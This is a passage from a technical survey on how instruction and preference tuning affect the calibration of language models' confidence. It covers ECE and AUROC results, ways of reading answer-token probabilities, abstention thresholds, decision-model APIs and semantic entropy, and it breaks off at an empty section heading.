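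In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied free-text answers instead of letters. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and their tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after tuning. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month.

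Part of the rise in ECE comes from lower accuracy. The tuned Llama model answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.3% for the base model. If its confidence had stayed the same, that drop could have added about 0.10 to the ECE. The other 0.15 or so must come from higher confidence.

The measure of confidence may also favour tuned models. Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the total log-probability divided by the number of tokens, then converted back to a probability. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.35 has a confidence of 0.35. If a model puts the same word, with the same probability, in a ten-token sentence and gives each of the other nine tokens a probability of 0.99, the confidence is 0.89. Models that reply in full sentences will therefore look more confident even if they give the answer word no higher probability.

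This could be one reason the chat template made such a difference here. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompt that their base versions received and counted the confident errors again.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Share of the rise that remains with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
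| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect. In their counts, tuned weights without a template do produce four to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But for two of the three models, most of the added errors disappear when the template is used. The MMLU results show the opposite pattern, possibly because an answer letter is a single token in either format.

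The same paper contains the strongest evidence that tuning destroys information as well as calibration. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones, hardly better than guessing. This result conflicts with other work that found tuned models' token probabilities still rank answers fairly well.

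Sampling may explain the conflict. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of those errors were stable, with the model repeating the same false name. Ten samples can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, since both will usually give ten identical answers. The researchers also sampled at T = 0.7 and removed the least likely tokens, which made the answers even more uniform. The model's probabilities could still contain a ranking that the samples don't show.

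### Which stage does the harm

A tuned model has usually gone through SFT as well as preference tuning, so comparing it with its base version does not show which stage changed the calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT only, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

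Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on example responses and tested it on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles, and on MMLU. This supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse on all three. They then applied RLHF to one of the fine-tuned models with worse calibration and found no significant further decline, even after three passes through the data.

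Other comparisons by Zhu and colleagues help explain the disagreement. They used examples from Alpaca, written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers, with both sets cut to the same size. Alpaca worsened calibration more, which they attribute to its repetitive content, since its creators had expanded 175 seed tasks into 52,000 examples. Calibration also got worse with almost every extra pass through the data. But when they trained only a small LoRA adapter and left the original weights unchanged, extra passes changed the ECE by only about 0.001. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model.

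These results look like overfitting. The training loss rewards accurate probabilities only on the training text, so a model that sees the same few thousand responses three times can lower the loss by memorising them. It then becomes too confident on new text. The source of the responses also matters, because a model trained to imitate another model's responses will at best be calibrated to what that model writes, which may be much less varied than what people write.

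So SFT can harm calibration, and the loss function alone does not determine whether it does. Zhu and colleagues' RLHF result is also weaker than it looks. They again used a LoRA adapter, which had protected calibration in their SFT experiments, and they started from a model whose calibration SFT had already damaged. A heavier RLHF run on a well-calibrated model could have given quite different results.

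Huang and colleagues found that several training stages harmed calibration in a Llama 3.1 8B lineage with public checkpoints. SFT made the first token of the answer less varied. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then widened the gaps between logits, which made the model more certain of its wrong answers.

The ranking of training methods can also reverse depending on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but after it finished its chain of thought, its confidence was the best guide to which answers were reliable. The SFT model's finished chains of thought were less useful for this because they resembled one another and had overlapping confidences.

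### One model, three training methods

The cleanest comparison would start from one model and change only the training method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) came close in *Know When You're Wrong*, where they trained Qwen3 4B for 1,600 steps with SFT, GRPO or DPO on data from the training sets of seven benchmarks. On classification tasks, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer labels. On mathematics and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

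| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT greatly improved both calibration and ranking. Xie and colleagues write in the abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the only support for this in their table is the fall in AUROC after DPO. Both methods lowered the ECE, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to the rise in accuracy, which accounts for much of it. On TriviaQA, however, GRPO cut the ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, so something other than accuracy must explain most of that drop.

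The starting point also limits the conclusions. The experiment began with a Qwen3 model that its developers had already trained with GRPO, not with a base model, which could explain why more GRPO did little additional harm to calibration. The experiment mainly shows that SFT can correct overconfidence caused by reinforcement learning.

This SFT was also unusual because its examples were labelled answers from the same benchmarks as the test. For mathematics and trivia, they included "Yes" and "No" labels for the model's own right and wrong answers, so the loss directly trained the probabilities that the researchers later measured. Ordinary SFT on example conversations has no such labels. The DPO run was unusual because the rejected response in the mathematics and trivia pairs was an empty string, so those pairs could not teach the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one.

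Even so, the contrast between SFT and GRPO is informative. Both methods started from the same weights and had access to the right answers on the same tasks, but only the one that penalised inaccurate probabilities produced accurate ones.

### Confidence that jumps from near 0 to near 1

Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows seven of the groups for TriviaQA. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when it judges its own answer.

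| Group | Start: confidence | Start: share right | SFT: confidence | SFT: share right | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.17 | 0.119 | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.24 | 0.228 | 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.34 | 0.312 | 0.23 | 0.000 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.45 | 0.457 | 0.44 | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.59 | 0.644 | 0.64 | 0.959 | 0.67 |
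| 7 | 1.000 | 0.74 | 0.784 | 0.81 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.938 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.96 |

In the starting model, confidence jumps from 0.234 to 0.977 between two groups whose accuracy differs by only ten percentage points. After SFT, confidence rises gradually with accuracy. After GRPO, confidence still jumps, but at a higher accuracy.

If tuning had only stretched the log-odds, an even chance would have stayed even, and the jump would come where half the answers are right. In the starting model it comes at about a quarter. A straight line in log-odds through the groups on either side of the jump gives

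true log-odds = 0.10 × reported log-odds − 1.04

The slope of 0.10 means the reported log-odds are stretched about tenfold. The negative intercept means they are also shifted upwards, so the model switches to "Yes" for answers with only a 26% chance of being right. After GRPO, the same calculation gives a slope of 0.12 and an intercept of 0.31, so the model switches at 58%. GRPO hardly changed the stretch, but it replaced the bias towards "Yes" with a slight bias towards "No". These are rough estimates from two points each, and the average confidence in a group near the switch may come from a mixture of values close to 0 and close to 1.

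The jump's new position makes sense given the reward. GRPO gave the model 1 point for a correct "Yes" or "No" and nothing for a wrong one, so a model that learned the best policy would switch at exactly 50%. The shift also explains how the ECE on TriviaQA could fall without a gain in accuracy, since a jump near 50% leaves smaller gaps than one near 26%.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the starting model's average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups. Accuracy rose across those groups from 65% to almost 100%. Scaling the log-odds alone would take a factor of more than 12 to turn a 65% chance into a probability of at least 0.9995. The groups still rank the answers well, but the ranking depends on digits after the third decimal place, so rounding probabilities to three places would lose most of it. Recording the log-odds instead would preserve it.

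The jump makes confidence hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that searches for documents only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%, so the operator could choose almost any balance between the number of searches and accuracy.

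The miscalibration of answer-letter probabilities is closer to a pure stretch than that of these self-assessments. On multiple-choice questions, Luo and colleagues found an ECE of 0.108 for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.167 for the tuned Qwen2.5 14B. Fitting one temperature per model to labelled answers reduced these to about 0.015 and 0.023. A large shift towards certain letters would have left more error. As with the result at T = 2.5, correcting the miscalibration with a temperature does not show what caused it.

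Luo and colleagues also converted the vectors at each layer into probabilities for the answer letters. On questions where the base and tuned Llama models chose the same answer, their predictions stayed similar from layer to layer, and tuning mainly raised the final confidence. Adjusting the temperature is a natural remedy for this. Where the models chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer. The tuned model reached its answer differently on these questions, so the same temperature may not work for them.

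### Beyond small open models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. A before-and-after test requires probabilities from both the base model and the tuned one, and developers of the strongest models seldom release their base models or probabilities. The main exception is GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI measured on a single subset of one benchmark. Developers have changed their tuning methods a great deal since then.

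The choice of models can also exaggerate the problem. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports poor calibration in four models trained with RLHF or DPO, but the models were chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated. The results are useful for testing a way to restore calibration, but they don't indicate how often preference tuning worsens it.

Some tuned models are well calibrated on some tasks. Xie and colleagues also tested GLM-4 9B as its developers released it, and its ECE was between 0.016 and 0.037 on three of the four classification tasks but 0.315 on TriviaQA, where it had to judge its own answers. Tuned models can also be underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on the school mathematics of GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

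It is hard to predict how the results carry over to larger models. High accuracy limits the ECE, so a low ECE on an easy benchmark would be weak evidence of how confident the model is when it is wrong. Heavier reinforcement learning could raise the ECE, as Kadavath and colleagues feared.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing calibration results alongside accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that tuning harms calibration partly because developers generally don't measure it. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. This encourages developers who tune for the highest score to make the model guess, without giving them a reason to preserve the probabilities that would show which answers were guesses.

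## The probability of a short answer as a sign of uncertainty

Tuning leaves many models with probabilities that are too extreme, but these probabilities can still be useful if they tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. This is easiest to check when a model answers a question with one token, such as the letter of an option, because a single probability then covers the whole answer.

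### From a token to a confidence

Getting a confidence from such an answer takes four steps.

1. Fix the format. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, told models to write only the letter and a full stop. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, ended their prompt with an opening bracket, so that a letter was the natural next token.
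2. Read the log-probabilities at the position of the letter and convert them to probabilities.
3. Add up the spellings of each option. "B" and "B" with a space in front are usually different tokens with separate probabilities.
4. Divide each option's total by the total for all the allowed options.

Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.50, "B" with a space 0.10, "A" 0.12, "C" 0.05 and "D" 0.03, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not options. The two forms of "B" add up to 0.60 and all the options add up to 0.80, so the model's confidence in option B is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

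The division can make a large difference. Xie and colleagues compared raw and normalised probabilities for five open-weight models on seven tasks, three of which used "Yes" or "No" judgments of the model's own answer. Normalising raised the average AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.54 to 0.75 but left that of GLM-4 9B at 0.79. It raised AUROC in 29 of the 35 combinations of model and task, and the largest fall was 0.018. On BoolQ, the raw probabilities of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.457, so they ranked answers slightly worse than guessing. A raw probability depends partly on how likely the model was to use the expected format, which can vary between questions for reasons unrelated to the right answer.

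Normalising can also hide a failure. If the four letters have a total probability of only 0.02 and "B" has 0.015, the confidence is again 0.75, although the model was almost certain to write something else. The options' total probability is therefore worth recording next to the confidence.

Nori and colleagues forced a valid answer by adding 25 to the logit of every option letter. This multiplies the odds of each letter against any token that isn't an option letter by about 72 billion, which practically rules out those tokens. The log-odds between any two letters stay the same, so sampling with this bias is equivalent to sampling from the letters' original probabilities, normalised to sum to 1.

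### When the first token is not the answer

A chat model may write "The answer is B" instead of starting with the letter as requested. The letter probabilities at the first position then apply to a reply the model was not going to give. To avoid this, Plaut and colleagues let the model write its reply, then searched it for the first letter followed by a full stop. If they found none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option. They used the probability of the token they found as the confidence. If the search failed, they set the confidence to zero and marked the answer wrong. The search failed in only 0.3% of 599,396 replies, mostly from weaker models.

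Format failures can make a confidence score look better than it is. Falcon 7B at first answered many questions with only a full stop or an end-of-text token. Plaut and colleagues traced this to a line break at the end of the prompt and removed the line break for that model. If they had kept these replies, wrong answers would have been very easy to detect, but only because a full stop alone is never a correct answer.

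### Preference for a letter or position

A model may favour "A" or the first option regardless of its content. Suppose that in the four-option example, with logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1, A's logit of 5 is made up of 4 for the option's content and 1 for the letter. If we swap the texts of the first two options, the text that moves to B has a logit of 4, and the text that moves to A has a logit of 3 + 1 = 4. Each then has a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.83 and 0.11 before the swap.

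Normalising cannot correct this preference, because the preference changes the log-odds between the options themselves. Asking the question with the options in both orders reveals it, and in this example averaging the two log-odds, 2 and 0, recovers the content gap of 1. The position effect in Lovering and colleagues' marble problems was such a preference.

### Four scores for the same answer

Besides the top probability, researchers measure confidence with the log-odds gap between the top two options, the largest raw logit, and entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and ln 4, or about 1.39, when four options are equally likely. The table compares the original example with three variations.

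| Logits of the four options | Top probability | Gap between top two | Entropy | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 0.831 | 2 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 8, 6, 5, 4 | 0.831 | 2 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 5, 3, 3, 3 | 0.711 | 2 | 0.92 | 5 |
| 5, 3.41, −5, −5 | 0.831 | 1.59 | 0.46 | 5 |

The gap between the two largest logits doesn't depend on any option below second place, so it stays at 2 when stronger third and fourth options reduce the top probability to 0.711. The top probability doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Entropy does, but it falls from 0.60 to 0.46 when that remaining probability is concentrated on a single option, even though the top answer is no more likely. The largest logit doesn't depend on the other options at all, so it differs between the first two rows even though their probabilities are identical.

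With only two options, the top probability, the margin between the top two options and the entropy rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. With more options, the difference in AUROC may still be small. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, in both languages. The top probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the margin in all four cases, by 0.002 for Qwen and about 0.016 for Jais.

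Plaut and colleagues found that the largest logit had a lower AUROC than the top probability for ten of the 12 models whose logits they could read. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.73 for the largest logit and 0.82 for the top probability. The largest logit still usually did better than guessing, presumably because a high top logit often has a wide lead over the others. The top probability is the natural default because it is the only one of the four measures that should equal the chance of being right.

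### What providers expose

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits, but providers of commercial models often return only a short list of the most likely tokens. Xie and colleagues requested the top 20 tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. If "No" is missing from the list, this makes the normalised confidence in "Yes" exactly 1 and its log-odds infinite. A safer method is to use the probability of the last listed token as an upper limit for any missing token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.90 and the twentieth token has 0.0004, "No" has at most 0.0004, so the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are at least 7.7.

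Some of the strongest models return no log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them. It also cannot answer without reasoning first, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*. Access has been inconsistent with older models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. Without the alternatives, a user cannot normalise the answer's probability.

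OpenAI also offers a Decisions API, generally available with GPT-6 Luna since October 22, 2026. The user supplies a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability for each one without writing any text. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent et al., 2026) describes this as part of a new class of decision models. Within a month of the release of Jev, the first popular decision model, independent leaderboards listed more than 100 such models. Users of these models don't have to extract and normalise probabilities themselves, but they cannot check how a closed model produces them.

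### Ranking without calibration

Plaut and colleagues ran the main early test of answer-token probabilities in chat models. They gave 14 models, 12 of them open-weight, multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They took the probability of the answer letter without normalising it over the options. Two wordings of the prompt gave similar results.

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Across models, calibration error did not correlate significantly with accuracy (r = −0.21), but AUROC correlated strongly with it (r = 0.83). The table shows averages over the five question sets and both prompts for eight of the models.

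| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. This conclusion has good support, because the AUROC of the ten most accurate models was significantly above 0.5 in 99 of 100 tests. Plaut and colleagues also expect ranking, but not calibration, to improve as models become more capable.

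The forecast is less certain because, with 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve considerably with accuracy. The interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.53 to 0.94. Both intervals treat the models as independent, although many belong to the same family. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC, since Mixtral is slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but has a much lower AUROC.

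Part of the rise in AUROC may also come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model always answers some four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, and its confidence separates the two groups perfectly. A quarter of its guesses are right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones. If the model guesses on 90% of the questions, its accuracy is 32.5% and its AUROC is 0.65. If it guesses on 20%, its accuracy is 85% and its AUROC is 0.97. A weak model can therefore have a low AUROC on multiple-choice questions even if its confidence perfectly separates its guesses from its other answers.

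Accuracy did not explain the differences between question sets. The average AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and 0.68 on HellaSwag, although the models were about equally accurate on both. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately misleading sentences lowered the AUROC, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.78 on WinoGrande.

### Evidence from newer models

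Later results confirm that tuned models can rank their answers well while being badly calibrated. Xie and colleagues tested five newer open-weight models on four tasks with answer labels. The table shows averages over those tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.6% | 0.74 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.76 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 0.79 | 0.165 |
| GLM-4 9B | 84.9% | 0.82 | 0.041 |
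| Qwen3 30B | 86.3% | 0.80 | 0.120 |

AUROC again tends to rise with accuracy. ECE falls as accuracy rises, but for every model except GLM-4 it is between 88% and 96% of the error rate, which is the upper limit on ECE for an overconfident model. These four models give most of their answers a confidence close to 1, whether the answers are right or wrong.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found the same split on questions about medical images. The probability of the option token was among the best methods for ranking answers on 11 of 12 models, even though it needs only one run and some alternatives need several. But on several models, it was among the worst calibrated.

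Decision models vary more. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 1,273 exam questions and found AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.90. Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90. Their mean probability was 0.982, and 98.3% were right. Solar Decide's answers in the same range had nearly the same mean probability, 0.979, but only 89.2% were right, so its error rate was about six times Jev's.

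A commercial product can be well calibrated on one task, but its calibration may not extend to others. Madrid-García and colleagues tested Jev on 172 rheumatology exam questions, where its mean probability matched its accuracy. On 52 harder diagnostic cases, its mean probability was 0.66 and its accuracy was 0.50.

### When to answer

A system can use these probabilities to decide when to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when p / (1 − p) is greater than c, so the system should answer when

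log-odds of being right > ln c

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (c = 1), the threshold ln c is zero, or a probability of 0.5. For c = 2 it is 0.69, a probability of two thirds, and for c = 9 it is 2.20, a probability of 0.9. If a wrong answer loses no points, as on most benchmarks, the threshold is minus infinity and guessing always raises the expected score.

The rule applies to true log-odds. If the reported log-odds x follow the linear map, with true log-odds a × x + b, the system should answer when

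x > (ln c − b) / a

The next table converts these thresholds back into reported probabilities. It uses a slope of 0.5, first with no intercept and then with an intercept of −0.55, which arises when all logits are twice as large as they should be and the top answer has three equally likely alternatives.

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Threshold if calibrated | Slope 0.5, intercept 0 | Slope 0.5, intercept −0.55 |
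|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

Overconfidence matters most when wrong answers carry a large penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c = 9 points and abstaining scores 0, then a system with a calibration slope of 0.5 and no intercept loses 1.5 points on average each time it answers at a reported probability of 0.90, because its true chance of being right is only 0.75.

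The operator can find the right threshold without knowing a and b by trying different cutoffs on questions with known answers and keeping the one with the best score. This works as long as the true chance rises with the reported one, even if the relation is curved, because every cutoff on the true scale then corresponds to some cutoff on the reported scale.

Plaut and colleagues tried this with 20 labelled questions. The table gives points per 100 questions, first when the model always answers and then with the chosen threshold.

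| Model | c = 1, always answers | c = 1, threshold | c = 2, always answers | c = 2, threshold | Abstentions at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −19.0 | −6.4 | −78.5 | −6.6 | 87.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |

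The gains are much larger at c = 2. Some are less impressive than they look, since a model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering. Llama 2 7B still scored below zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain is more convincing because its score was already positive.

Using half of all the questions to choose the threshold helped only a little more, raising the c = 2 score to 27.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. But 20 questions can be too few for a particular task. On HellaSwag with c = 1, the chosen threshold lowered Yi 34B's score from 51.0 to 46.6. Accurate models also make few errors to use in choosing a threshold. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 95.7% of ARC-Challenge questions, so a sample of 20 would contain less than one error on average. With its chosen threshold, the model never abstained on that set.

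No threshold can make up for a top probability that ranks correct answers poorly against wrong ones. In the Arabic and English medical tests, Jais had an AUROC of only 0.615 in English. Even among the 20% of answers with the highest top probability, 43% were wrong.

A threshold chosen for one model or task may also fail on another. In tests by Freyer and colleagues, the error rate among answers above a cutoff of 0.90 ranged from 1.7% for Jev to 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. Madrid-García and colleagues applied the same cutoff to Jev and found that 98.5% of the answers above it were right on the exam questions, but only 84.6% on the diagnostic cases. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from just 13 answers.

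The probabilities can also change when a user repeats a question. Over three runs, Freyer and colleagues got exactly the same probability for Jev's chosen answer on only 45% of questions. The average change between runs was small, about 0.015, but it could move an answer's probability from 0.89 to 0.91, across the cutoff. Four other decision models returned identical probabilities every time.

How often a model declines to answer is a measure of its behaviour rather than its probabilities. Plaut and colleagues required models to answer with a letter, and the models nearly always did, even when the letter's probability was low. The models often guessed, but the better models' probabilities still helped to identify the guesses. A model that often writes "I don't know" may be declining questions it would have answered correctly.

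## Uncertainty in long answers and after reasoning

When an answer is a single token, its probability can be used directly as a measure of confidence. For a sentence, a page or a chain of reasoning, many token probabilities have to be combined into one number. Multiplying them, the obvious method, gives a poor measure of confidence.

### One meaning, many wordings

The product of the token probabilities, called the sequence probability, falls as an answer gets longer, however certain its content is. It also covers only one way of putting the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives these probabilities:

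| Full text of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.22 |
| It's Canberra | 0.18 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.15 |
| Canberra is the capital | 0.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 |

"Sydney" is the most probable single text because it has only one wording, while Canberra's probability is split among four. Those four add up to 0.65, so the log-odds of Canberra as a meaning are 0.62, compared with −1.27 for its most probable wording.

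A common way to correct for the effect of length is length normalisation, which replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. The method assumes that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length.

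In the example, if each word is one token, normalisation raises the six-word sentence from 0.15 to 0.73 and leaves "Sydney" at 0.30. The six scores now add up to 2.29. Rescaling them to add up to one gives Canberra 0.85 instead of 0.65, only because Canberra has the longer wordings. If the model had written long sentences about Sydney, normalisation would have favoured Sydney. Normalisation also lets predictable filler words hide an uncertain name, as in the earlier example of a ten-word sentence.

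The more probable response is not always the better one, even when length and wording play no part. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a method that raises the probability of every complete response to a power α and then rescales. This multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by α. They prove that the chance P of a right response changes with α at the rate P(1 − P)δ, where δ is the average log-probability of right responses minus that of wrong ones. On the log-odds scale, the rate is simply δ. Raising α therefore improves accuracy on questions where right responses have the higher average log-probability, and reduces it where wrong responses do. On 20 competition mathematics problems, no single α suited every problem. One problem needed α = 16 for its best accuracy, while the model already solved another every time at α = 2.

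### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with competing wordings by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The method of Farquhar and colleagues has four steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the question at T = 1, leaving out the least likely tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. The researchers had GPT-3.5 judge this.
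3. Give each group a probability, either from the normalised probabilities of its texts or, in the "discrete" version, from its share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

If six of the ten answers name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be zero if all ten named the same city in ten different ways, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they named ten different cities. With the exact probabilities in the table above, the entropy is 1.67 over texts and 0.79 over meanings, and the difference of 0.88 is uncertainty about wording alone.

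Semantic entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that semantic confidence, which is the share of the largest group (0.6 in this sample), was calibrated in base models.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next. The researchers tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of free-text questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple mathematics. They treated a separate answer, generated at T = 0.1, as the model's real answer. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

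| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact texts | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal vectors | 0.687 |

The discrete version performed about as well as the full one, so the method also works for models that do not return token probabilities.

Semantic entropy's main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their claims, but *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows how much they matter on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 there, against 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that read the model's internal vectors. Such classifiers need labelled answers, however, and the one Farquhar and colleagues trained did worse on questions that differed from its training set. Repeated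 errors would also explain the AUROC of only 0.51 that Huang and colleagues found in tuned models.

The grouping can fail too. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these answers into different groups, so its uncertainty estimate was too high when there was hardly any uncertainty.

Ten samples can also miss a meaning. They miss an answer with a probability of 0.05, like Melbourne, 60% of the time, and on average these gaps make the discrete entropy too low. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) and *SENECA* (2026) propose corrections for unseen meanings. The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of their total probability, which is the share of sampled answers whose meaning occurs only once. One of the ten answers above has such a meaning, so the estimated chance that the next answer brings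 a new meaning is 1 in 10.

Other variants aim to simplify the grouping or reduce the computation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) replaces the judgments of implication with distances between embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and reports only a limited loss in performance. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) lists versions that use degrees of similarity instead of separate groups, which should help with cases like the BSkyB dates. Semantic entropy probes, a 2024 method by Jannik Kossen and colleagues, avoid repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the network's internal vectors.

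When answers are single letters, there are no alternative wordings to merge, so semantic entropy and token entropy should agree if they describe the same distribution. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an example where they differ widely. A small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Five samples from a distribution with almost zero entropy would practically always be "D", so these samples presumably came from a different prompt or a higher temperature. The example therefore probably doesn't show that semantic entropy finds uncertainty the token probabilities lack.

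### When scoring favours short answers

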